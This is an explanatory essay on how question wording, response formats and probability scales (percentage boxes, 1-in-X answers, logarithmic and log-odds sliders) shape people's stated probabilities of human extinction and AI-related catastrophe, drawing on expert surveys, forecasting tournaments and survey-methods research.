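# Asking people for the probability of catastrophe: how question wording, response scales and probability words change the answers

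## What a probability question asks and how answers are recorded

Polls about global catastrophe ask people how likely humanity is to go extinct or suffer some other worldwide disaster. Many concern artificial intelligence (AI); others cover nuclear war, pandemics or all causes together. The respondents may be scientists, practised forecasters, readers of a website or a sample of the public. The pollster turns their stated beliefs into numbers. Journalists and policy writers then quote a typical number (5%, say), and other people use it in their calculations.

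Academic researchers run some of these polls. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which drew answers from 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute runs others. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents its 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paired subject experts with superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in short-run forecasting tournaments. The institute also polls a standing panel of experts and forecasters every month, which *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes. Online communities poll their own members on discussion forums or on forecasting sites such as Metaculus.

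In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, compared the figures to the surveys of expected inflation that central banks follow. He argued that policy debates already assume the risks are large enough to matter, and that a published number lets people state their starting point. Some analysts also use the numbers directly in cost-benefit calculations. Rodriguez mentioned a study of whether scientific progress is worth its dangers. Its results changed a great deal depending on whether its author used the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'.

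### Belief without an answer key

A probability can describe a frequency. A weather service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days can later count how many of them were wet. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of 67 published estimates of catastrophic risk, contrasts this with subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes an event will happen. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) traces the idea back at least to Frank Ramsey's work of 1926. Bets give subjective probability a concrete meaning. Someone who puts the probability of an event at 5% should think a ticket that pays $100 if it happens is worth $5. With human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect, so respondents can rely only on introspection.

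For some hazards, such as asteroid impacts, analysts can estimate a rate from the gaps between past events. An unprecedented event has no such record, and models do not reliably make up for its absence. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza will cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

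Waiting to see what happens also settles little. The blog post *The Extinction Tournament* asks who will have been right if humanity reaches 2100, the people who gave AI-caused extinction a 3% chance or those who gave it 0.4%. The first group gave survival a probability of 97% and the second 99.6%, so survival would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 99.6/97, or about 1.03. Humanity would have to survive more than a hundred independent periods like this one to favour it by twenty to one.

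Track records on easier questions do not clearly carry over to questions about catastrophe. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous used questions that would resolve soon, about events the designers considered between 10% and 90% likely. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from its 2022 tournament with what happened and found no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

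Some people conclude that asking for the probability of a catastrophe is meaningless. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace doubts about whether unique events can have probabilities to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a similar doubt about AI, arguing that no class of past events resembles extinction by AI closely enough to provide a rate. Tetlock and colleagues answer that anyone who decides which threats deserve money already relies on unstated probability judgments. That seems to show that people need such judgments, but it doesn't show that the judgments are any good.

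Survey respondents report what they believe about the future, and researchers can check some of these reports for consistency without waiting for 2100. Barring a very slow decline, extinction cannot be more likely than a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, because extinction would include such a disaster. Similarly, a 5% chance is 1 in 20, so someone who types 5% and a minute later writes "1 in 10,000" for the same event has misreported a belief at least once, or had no settled belief to report.

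### The parts of a survey item

The item from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI that other pollsters have borrowed begins "What probability do you put on", then names a cause, "future AI advances", and an event, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It sets no condition, so respondents must imagine how governments and companies will behave. They answer by writing a number in a blank. The item has no deadline, and the median answer to this version was 5%. A different random group of respondents received a version that adds "within the next 100 years". Grace and colleagues also had respondents assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes, the worst of which was labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

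The deadline and conditions in a question can change the answer greatly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the panel's May–June 2026 wave, gives experts' probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. If progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by that year. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the median was 10% by 2100. The second figure is 125 times the first, but the two are consistent because they have different deadlines and conditions.

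Neighbouring questions also change answers, though there is less reason why they should. O'Hagan gave people on training courses some figures from the 2011 census, then asked for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims and the probability that they had more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. This is anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. The participants were not a random sample, but O'Hagan assigned the question order at random and saw the same pattern in nearly every course.

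Changing the event, the deadline or the condition in an item makes it a new question, which a sensible respondent may well answer differently. The answer should stay the same if only the response format or the neighbouring questions change, because the question itself has not changed.

### Extinction, catastrophe and "doom"

Even a question about extinction needs a boundary, and the 2022 tournament counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, raises harder problems. Humanity will certainly die out eventually, so people fear premature extinction. And the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if other intelligent, sentient beings took humanity's place and flourished, though a question that just says "human extinction" would still count that outcome.

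A catastrophe defined by deaths needs a threshold, and thresholds vary widely. The institute's threshold of more than 10% of humanity is over 800 million people today. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, repeated over three rounds, about harms in the next five years. According to the summary post *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. On a business-as-usual path, the experts put the chance of such an outcome above 10% in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. These estimates are not directly comparable with the 0.08% above because they refer to a very different event.

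The threshold also changes how far apart groups look. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction.

Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which also covers any permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a desirable future. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, and a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent. The definition she comes closest to endorsing is an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 90% or 50%. This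 definition is awkward for a pollster because two respondents could agree on everything that will happen and still give different probabilities if they disagree about how bad it would be.

"P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and lists well-known people's figures, from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These people may have had different events or dates in mind, so the list can't be read as a poll.

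### Ways of writing and recording an answer

If an event has probability *p*, the odds against it are (1 − *p*) to *p*, and the X in "1 in X" is 1/*p*. The base-10 logarithm of *p* drops by one each time *p* falls tenfold. The log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each row below shows one belief in every notation.

| Probability | Percentage | Odds against | 1 in X | log10 *p* | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
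| 0.5 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 in 2 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 19 to 1 | 1 in 20 | −1.30 | −2.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 | −3 | −6.91 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.00001% | 9,999,999 to 1 | 1 in 10 million | −7 | −16.12 |

The conversions lose no information, but the scales space the same beliefs very differently. A drop from 50% to 5% is 45 percentage points, while a drop from 0.1% to 1 in 10 million is less than a tenth of a point. On the log10 scale, the first drop covers one unit and the second covers four. Log-odds behave much like logarithms for small probabilities, but they also separate beliefs near certainty, with 99.9% at +6.91 and 0.1% at −6.91. Neither scale can represent an answer of exactly zero.

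The simplest response format is a blank for a typed number, usually a percentage. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the borrowed survey item to 241 AI language models and asked for a number between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as needed. In the 1-in-X format, the respondent fills in X. With a slider, the respondent drags a marker along a line, and the designer decides whether equal distances represent equal percentage points or equal ratios. Some surveys instead fix the probability, for instance at 50%, and ask by what year the event becomes that likely. Others have respondents divide 100% among several outcomes. Pollsters may also show events of known probability, such as death by lightning, for reference.

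Other formats ask people to choose from a list. Number ranges spare them from inventing a figure, a probability vocabulary offers only words such as "unlikely", and labelled options combine the two. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used seven labelled options, from "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" to "Above 95% (near certain)". To calculate averages, they replaced each range with its midpoint, so anyone in the lowest range counted as 2.5%. For a respondent who believed the chance was 1 in 10 million, that is 250,000 times too high. Labels also differ between surveys, with "unlikely" meaning 5–20% in this one and 10–40% in one question of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

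### Why two answers differ

People sometimes give different probabilities because they believe different things. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Both groups had the same definition, under which a collapse short of extinction counted only if it lasted at least a million years. Karger told Rodriguez that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic, largely understood one another's arguments, and converged very little. It is hard to attribute the gap to how answers were recorded. Much of it did concern timing, though. When asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptical group 30%.

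People can also read the same words differently. In the institute's 2026 wave, some panellists wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two panellists could agree on the chance of a war that AI helps to plan and that kills a billion people, but disagree about whether to count it as AI-related.

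A format effect is a change in answers that the response format causes while the event stays the same. Comparisons between published polls rarely isolate it. Kestin and Soares took their question from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI and put it to people who had come to hear a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median respondent chose the 40–60% range, while the median among the researchers in the original survey was 5%. The formats differed, since Kestin and Soares offered ranges and the researchers filled in a blank. But the respondents differed too, Kestin and Soares told theirs to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", and more than two years of AI progress separated the polls. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap, if any, the format caused.

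Isolating the effect of a response format requires an experiment that assigns formats to respondents at random. Pollsters have good reason to run such experiments, because the median answer about extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when one group of college graduates saw reference events and filled in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage.

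## The case for asking for a plain percentage

For decades, survey researchers have asked people to put a percentage in an empty box. The Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans that began in 1992, asks for the percent chance of events such as living to 75, losing a job and a US economic depression. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* describes percentage chance as a widely used format in leading official surveys, but it also cites research suggesting that ordinary people express their beliefs better as frequencies, such as 3 days in 100.

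An empty box lists no options, so respondents get no hint of what a normal answer looks like. It can also record 3%, 0.3% and 0.0003% as different answers, whereas everyone below 5% had to share one option in Kestin and Soares's poll. Analysts can sort typed numbers into ranges later, but they can't recover a number from a range. If two pollsters ask the same question with a box, they can compare their medians directly, while polls that list ranges are only fully comparable if the ranges share boundaries.

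Numbers are also harder to misunderstand than words. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found this in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers can also be scored against what happens. An essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* argues that unless experts state their confidence explicitly and someone compares it with events, nobody can tell how accurately they judge their own knowledge.

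Typed percentages have a decent record on events that researchers can check. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, cite evidence that the average survival probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study are very close to those in life tables, and that individuals' answers help predict who survives. In another study they cite, teenage girls' stated probabilities of having chlamydia predicted who later tested positive, even after accounting for the risk factors the girls reported. But people know a lot about their own health, and nobody has comparable private knowledge about human extinction.

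### Bensinger's survey of AI risk researchers

Rob Bensinger, who has criticised the answer options of a multiple-choice survey, used an open format for his own. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The recipients included researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", the first because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research and the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

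The median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. A few dozen people gave these answers in May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the 38% who replied may have differed from those who didn't.

The survey is still a good example of what a box can capture. The answers Bensinger quotes range from 1.9% to 98%. One respondent gave 1.9% to the first question and 2% to the second, a difference that no practical list of options would preserve. Another gave 20% and 90%, and explained that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. The raw numbers also let Bensinger test his 2017 guess that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents did. He couldn't have checked this if the lowest option on a list had covered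 everything up to 25%.

The empty answer box also caused some trouble. Most people typed decimals, but one typed "80" and "70" and another typed "15" twice, which Bensinger could easily read as percentages. An answer of "0.5" to a question about extinction might be harder to interpret, because it could mean an even chance or half a percent. One respondent typed ranges, 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.9, and Bensinger left that person off his chart. People filling in an empty box can also still be influenced by numbers they have seen elsewhere. Bensinger had quoted his prediction in an online discussion shortly before the survey, and he warned that it might have anchored anyone who was following.

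### Whether the extra digits contain information

Many of Bensinger's respondents added that their probabilities were unstable, or that more thought might change them. A sceptic could fairly ask why a pollster should record 19% for them rather than "unlikely". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities contain information about what will happen. They used 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 volunteers between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters. The volunteers gave numerical probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

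The researchers measured error with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. To simulate vaguer formats, the researchers cut the probability scale into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, 70% and 99% both became 83.3%. Two bins stood for phrases such as "we judge", three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for the vocabularies in US intelligence guidelines. The researchers then calculated how much the average score on each question had risen. The table gives the mean increase in error.

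| Forecasters | Seven bins, official 2015 ranges | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Most people's forecasts lost little accuracy when rounded into seven bins, especially with the official ranges, which are narrower near 0 and 100%. Superforecasters lost far more. Their percentage losses look large partly because their errors were already small, and partly because a few questions pull the mean up (their median loss with two bins was 142%). On average, a superforecaster needed about 11 equal bins to avoid a measurable loss of accuracy. An hour of training in probabilistic reasoning and working in a team were both associated with more useful detail in forecasts, but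 education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill. This is encouraging for pollsters who want numbers from people without a mathematical background.

The loss should matter most for catastrophes if it is largest for very small probabilities. In *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, Friedman told the Early Warning Project that the loss was largest there, and that forecasters could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance. He was discussing an earlier version of the study, and in the published version the pattern holds clearly only for superforecasters. When Friedman and colleagues used seven equal bins, the superforecasters' error rose by an average of 86% for forecasts in the lowest and highest bins, and by 2% for forecasts near an even chance.

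Rounding a forecast to the midpoint of a bin tends to raise its expected error by a larger proportion when the probability is close to zero. Suppose a forecaster says *p*, and events of that kind happen a fraction *p* of the time. The expected Brier score is then *p*(1 − *p*). Replacing *p* with a midpoint *m* adds (*m* − *p*)², so the proportional loss is (*m* − *p*)²/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Moving a forecast from 45% to 50% raises the expected error by 1%. Moving one from 2% to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bins, is a shift of about the same size, but it raises the expected error by about 13% because the original error was much smaller. Moving a correct forecast of 0.1% to the same midpoint raises the expected error by almost 500%.

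This all assumes that the small probabilities are accurate. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts raised the mean error by 3.4% but slightly lowered the median error. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding those forecasts improved both the mean and the median. Overconfidence would explain why rounding helped. Answers of exactly 0 or 100% made up 19% of the data, and someone who gives 0% to events that sometimes happen may well score better if a researcher rounds that answer to 7%.

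Most respondents to a catastrophe poll aren't superforecasters, and the forecasts in this study were for an average of only 76 days ahead. The project also never assigned people to different response formats. All the forecasters entered numbers, which Friedman and colleagues then rounded. So the study is good evidence against rounding numbers that people have already given, but weaker evidence that people give better estimates when they type a number than when they choose from a list.

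### "Fifty-fifty" and other round answers

The best-known weakness of the open box is that people type 50 too often. Surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, have found a spike at 50 that looks out of place. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty = 50%?*, concluded that some people type 50 because they are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", meaning they have no idea. The spike vanished when the researchers offered a scale with explicit options. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, also describe people who use 50 to stand for the phrase without intending a probability of 50%.

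A 50 of this kind is a focal answer, a conventional number that people give more often than they would if they judged carefully. It can badly distort the average in a poll about a rare catastrophe. Suppose eight of ten respondents believe the chance is 1% and answer 1, while the other two answer 50 to mean "no idea". The mean is 10.8%, although nobody believes the chance is close to that. The median is still 1%, which is a good reason to report medians.

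Respondents round other numbers too. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding in the 2006 wave of the Health and Retirement Study. They suggested that people may round to keep communication simple or to convey that they have only partial knowledge. To account for this, they used each person's answers to many questions to infer how coarsely that person rounds, then treated each answer as an interval. For example, if someone rounds to the nearest 10, "10%" may mean anything from 5% to 15%.

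*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extended the analysis to seven waves. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone who studies unlikely events, but fine answers were still rare. When asked for the chance of a US economic depression within ten years, 23% of respondents said 50%, and only about 1% gave a number that wasn't a multiple of five. About 7% gave such a number when asked for the chance of paying more than $8,000 out of pocket for medical care in the next year.

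Although a box accepts any value, few people in a general survey enter anything but round numbers. For questions about extinction, rounding loses the most information at the bottom of the scale. A person who rounds to the nearest 5 will type 0 for every belief below 2.5%, so 1 in 50 and 1 in 10 million become the same answer. Some critics also claim that asking for a percentage leads people to answer between 1 and 99.

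### Telling a real 50% from a shrug

One reply is that most 50s are rounded beliefs, not admissions of ignorance. Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, modelled answers to four questions that the same people were asked seven times over 12 years in the Health and Retirement Study. People who round to the nearest 50 give 0s and 100s as well as 50s, so a question with many 0s and 100s should also get a good number of 50s, even if nobody uses 50 to mean "no idea". By this reasoning, rounding explained almost all of the 50s on three of the four questions. The fourth, which asked whether poor health would limit the respondent's work within ten years, had too many 50s for its number of 0s and 100s. *Survey response in probabilistic questions and its impact on inference*, a study of Dutch workers' pension expectations, also found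 substantial rounding but few focal answers.

This slightly strengthens the case for the box. A 50 that comes from rounding to the nearest 50 could stand for any belief from 25% to 75%. But it still reflects a belief, and on a question about extinction it would mean the respondent thinks the risk is very high.

Pollsters can also ask people what they meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, then say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say that they had no idea or that no one can know. Answers with such explanations also matched people's actual health less well. A follow-up like this adds only one question and leaves the percentage box unchanged. The comment field in Bensinger's survey served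 a similar purpose. One person who had typed 50% for the second question wrote that their answer would fall to about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading of it, so their 50% clearly didn't mean "I don't know".

It's less obvious what to do with respondents who say they don't know. Focal 50s are more common among people with low numeracy, so dropping these respondents would tilt the sample towards the numerate. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) proposed keeping them and redistributing the surplus 50s over the rest of the scale, using answers on an explicit numerical scale as a guide. That may correct the overall distribution, but it can't show what any particular respondent believes.

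### Boxes against visual scales

Bruine de Bruin and Carman later compared response formats in a randomised experiment with 5,366 members of a Dutch panel recruited from the national population register. They asked each person up to 18 probability questions, most of them about health. Of the participants, 1,801 typed a percentage, 1,787 clicked on a line that ran from 0 to 100%, and 1,778 clicked on the same line and then refined their answer in a magnified view of the area around the click.

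With the box, 31% of answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100, compared with 5% with either visual scale. Much of this difference is an artefact, because the visual scales recorded two decimal places and a person who aimed for 50 might land on 50.37. When the researchers rounded every answer to a whole percentage to correct for this, the shares were 32% for the box, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnifier. The share of 50s alone was only 4 or 5 percentage points lower on the visual scales than with the box. Even these differences may overstate the effect of the visual scales, since a click meant as 50 can also land on 49.

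The box does not seem to have filled the data with meaningless answers, which would have noticeably weakened the correlations between its results and other facts about the respondents. In all three formats, people's stated probability of dying rose with age, and their beliefs about flu correlated with whether they got a flu shot. Most of these correlations did not differ significantly between formats, though where they did, the visual scales did slightly better than the box. The average probabilities did not differ systematically either. People with low numeracy seemed to benefit most from the visual scales. They gave focal answers 9 percentage points more often than other people when they typed, and about equally often when they clicked.

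Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend replacing the box with the plain line. That seems reasonable, though not urgent, for everyday health risks. For extinction, the line has a worse problem than the box, because someone who believes the chance is 0.1% and someone who believes it is 1 in 10 million have to click on practically the same spot. In a box, they can type different numbers. A poll with a box could use a remedy from an earlier experiment that the paper cites. People whose first answer fell between 0 and 1% got a second question that magnified that range. They gave fewer zeros, and their answers better predicted their attitudes and reported behaviour.

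## The case for logarithmic scales, 1-in-X answers and reference events

Percentages make a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction look much like a 1 in 10 million chance. But with about 8 billion people alive, 1 in 1,000 implies 8 million expected deaths and 1 in 10 million implies 800. A government that spent money in proportion to expected deaths would spend 10,000 times as much on the larger risk. A poll meant to inform such decisions should give respondents a way to express ratios between small probabilities.

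Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about the lessons of its 2022 tournament, says that people usually treat very unlikely events as if their probability were zero, but tend to overestimate that probability when asked about it. Polling people about extinction may therefore push their answers up. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even talented and motivated forecasters won't produce the necessary data unless the response options let them reliably express distinctions far below 1%.

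There is some evidence that scales based on ratios help people use small probabilities sensibly. In one experiment, researchers asked people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying. In theory, the payment should be roughly proportional to the reduction. The answers fitted this pattern among people who saw the risk on a logarithmic scale or as an array of 25,000 dots, but not among those who saw it on a linear scale. However, these people were shown the probabilities, whereas poll respondents have to estimate them.

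### Where a belief sits on a slider

Let *s* be the position of a slider's marker, from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. On a linear slider, the probability *p* equals *s*, so probabilities below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the length, or 0.6 pixels on a slider 600 pixels wide. Many sliders are coarser still. The one in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* accepted only whole numbers, and the researchers acknowledged that answers close to 1 might be hard to give, especially on a phone.

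On a logarithmic slider, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so log *p* has to rise in a straight line as *s* increases. Zero has no logarithm, so the designer must choose a lowest value, *m*, for the left end. At *s* = 0, log *p* equals log *m*. At *s* = 1, the probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The straight line between these points is log *p* = (1 − *s*) log *m*, which means that

*p* = *m*^(1 − *s*).

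Solving for the position gives *s* = 1 − log *p* / log *m*. If *m* is one in a million, each tenfold change takes up a sixth of the slider and the midpoint is 0.1%. The base-10 logarithm of 5% is −1.30, so 5% sits at 1 − 1.30/6, or 78% of the way along.

A logarithmic slider works well for people who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 1 in 10,000, but badly for people who think catastrophe is more likely than not. All answers between 50% and 100% are squeezed into the last 5% of the slider. On a 600-pixel slider, 95% and 99% are less than two pixels apart.

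A log-odds slider treats both ends alike. Suppose it runs from *m* to 1 − *m*, and let *L* = ln((1 − *m*)/*m*), the log-odds at the right end. The position of a belief is then

*s* = 1/2 + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / (2*L*).

When *m* is one in a million, *L* is 13.8. The table shows each belief's position on each slider as a percentage of the slider's length.

| Belief | Linear | Logarithmic | Log-odds |
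|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 66.7% | 33.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 78.3% | 39.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.6% | 60.7% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.9% | 66.6% |

The drawback of this slider is that beliefs from 5% to 95% take up only 21% of its length, compared with 90% on a linear slider. Small probabilities also get half the space they have on the logarithmic slider.

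Log-odds also suit arguments about evidence, because a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by the same factor wherever they start, and so moves every marker the same distance. Evidence that halves the odds takes one person from 99% to 98% and another from 1% to 0.5%, and both markers move by 2.5% of the slider. In one online discussion, a participant found that people with very different views could agree more easily that something reduces doom "by 1 bit" (a halving of the odds) than that it cuts doom by 50%. Another participant was surprised by this and unsure what the log-odds added.

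Many people find logarithmic scales hard to read. In a survey of professional ecologists, 93% correctly interpreted graphs with linear scales, but only 56% did so with logarithmic scales on both axes. A slider that displays the probability as the marker moves should avoid much of this difficulty, because respondents don't have to work out the value from the marker's position.

A display like that wouldn't stop people from treating the middle of a logarithmic scale as an average. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) found a related problem in forecasts of case numbers. Forecasters who expressed their uncertainty on a logarithmic scale drew curves that looked reasonable on that scale, but the curves were skewed towards high values when the researchers converted them to ordinary numbers. The skew was larger for dates further ahead, about which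 the forecasters were less certain. Forecasts made on an ordinary scale had very little skew.

A logarithmic slider could also lead people to understate their probabilities. Suppose someone finds two arguments equally convincing, one implying a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other 0.01%. Their overall probability should be the average of the two, about 0.5%, but the halfway point between them on the slider is 0.1%. People who choose that midpoint would understate their own belief by a factor of about five.

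### Choosing the lowest value

The midpoint of a logarithmic slider that runs from *m* to 1 is the square root of *m*. If *m* is 1 in 1,000, the midpoint is 3.2%, and if *m* is 1 in a billion, it is about 0.003%. Respondents who click the middle to mean "no idea", as some people type 50 in a box, would give answers on these two sliders that differ by a factor of 1,000. Respondents with a vague belief may also take the range as a hint about which answers are normal.

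There is good evidence that the options listed on a response scale change the probabilities people give. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, showed 191 adults, most of them students, 32 short descriptions of imaginary psychiatric patients and asked for the probability that each would harm someone within three years. One group's scale ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The other group's scale added five options from "less than 1 chance in 1,000" to 5%, and its top option was "greater than 40%". The mean answer was 44% on the first scale and 12% on the second.

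Capping the scale at 40% probably accounts for some of that drop, but it can't easily explain why answers of 10% or less rose from 11% of the total to 68%. Respondents also said whether they considered each patient dangerous. They typically started calling patients dangerous at 60% on the ordinary scale and 20% on the other, but both were about 60% of the way up the list. This suggests that people had a rough sense of how worrying a patient was and chose a position to match, whatever number was printed there.

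Expertise and instruction don't seem to stop the response scale from influencing answers. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real cases. These clinicians also gave lower probabilities when the scale had more small options, and teaching them how to make such judgments did not remove the effect.

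The choice of scale matters less for ranking risks. In Slovic and Monahan's experiment, the 32 patients' average probabilities on the two scales had a correlation of 0.95. A logarithmic slider with a badly chosen *m* might still show which of several catastrophes people consider most likely, even if the probabilities are unreliable.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make an argument in *Probing the Improbable* that bears on how low *m* should go. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, the figure holds only if the underlying argument is sound. Suppose the calculation gives 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possible flaw alone contributes 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident enough about advanced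 AI to justify an answer near 1 in a billion, but some people may still believe the risk is that low, and a poll should record what people believe.

Answers of zero need separate treatment. Metaculus avoids them by accepting only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%, so a forecast of 0.1% may come from someone who believes the probability is lower. The community website LessWrong has accepted zeros in its member surveys but counted them as "epsilon", an unspecified tiny amount. After the 2014 survey, one respondent complained that they couldn't tell how precise to be without knowing the size of epsilon, so they had rounded everything below 0.5% to 0. They said they would probably have done more work if the instructions had asked for enough decimals to avoid 0 and 100.

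A logarithmic slider could label its left end "1 in a million or less" and have a separate button for "impossible". This would separate people who mean zero from people who mean a very small probability. An analyst who averages the logarithms still has to replace each zero with a small positive number, and the average depends on which number they choose. Suppose nine people answer 1% and one answers 0. Counting the zero as one in a million gives an average of 0.4%, and counting it as one in a billion gives 0.2%. The median is 1% either way.

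### Enlarging only the bottom of the line

A designer can enlarge only the part of the scale below 1%. The magnifier scale of Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2000) is a linear scale with a magnifying glass over the range from 0 to 1%, and the scale inside the glass is logarithmic. Bruine de Bruin and Carman credit them with this kind of scale and included a line with a magnified view in their own experiment.

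The magnifier scale's developers tested it on 100 veterans and family members and 107 university staff and students. Each person estimated the chances of six events with the magnifier scale, two ordinary linear scales and a 1-in-X format, then repeated the task about two weeks later. To check validity, the developers compared the order of each person's estimates with that person's direct ranking of the events. For the magnifier scale, the correlation was 0.72 between estimates and rankings and 0.55 between the two sessions, about as good as for the linear scales. Only 2% of answers on the magnifier scale were missing or incorrect, and 65% of people found it easy to use.

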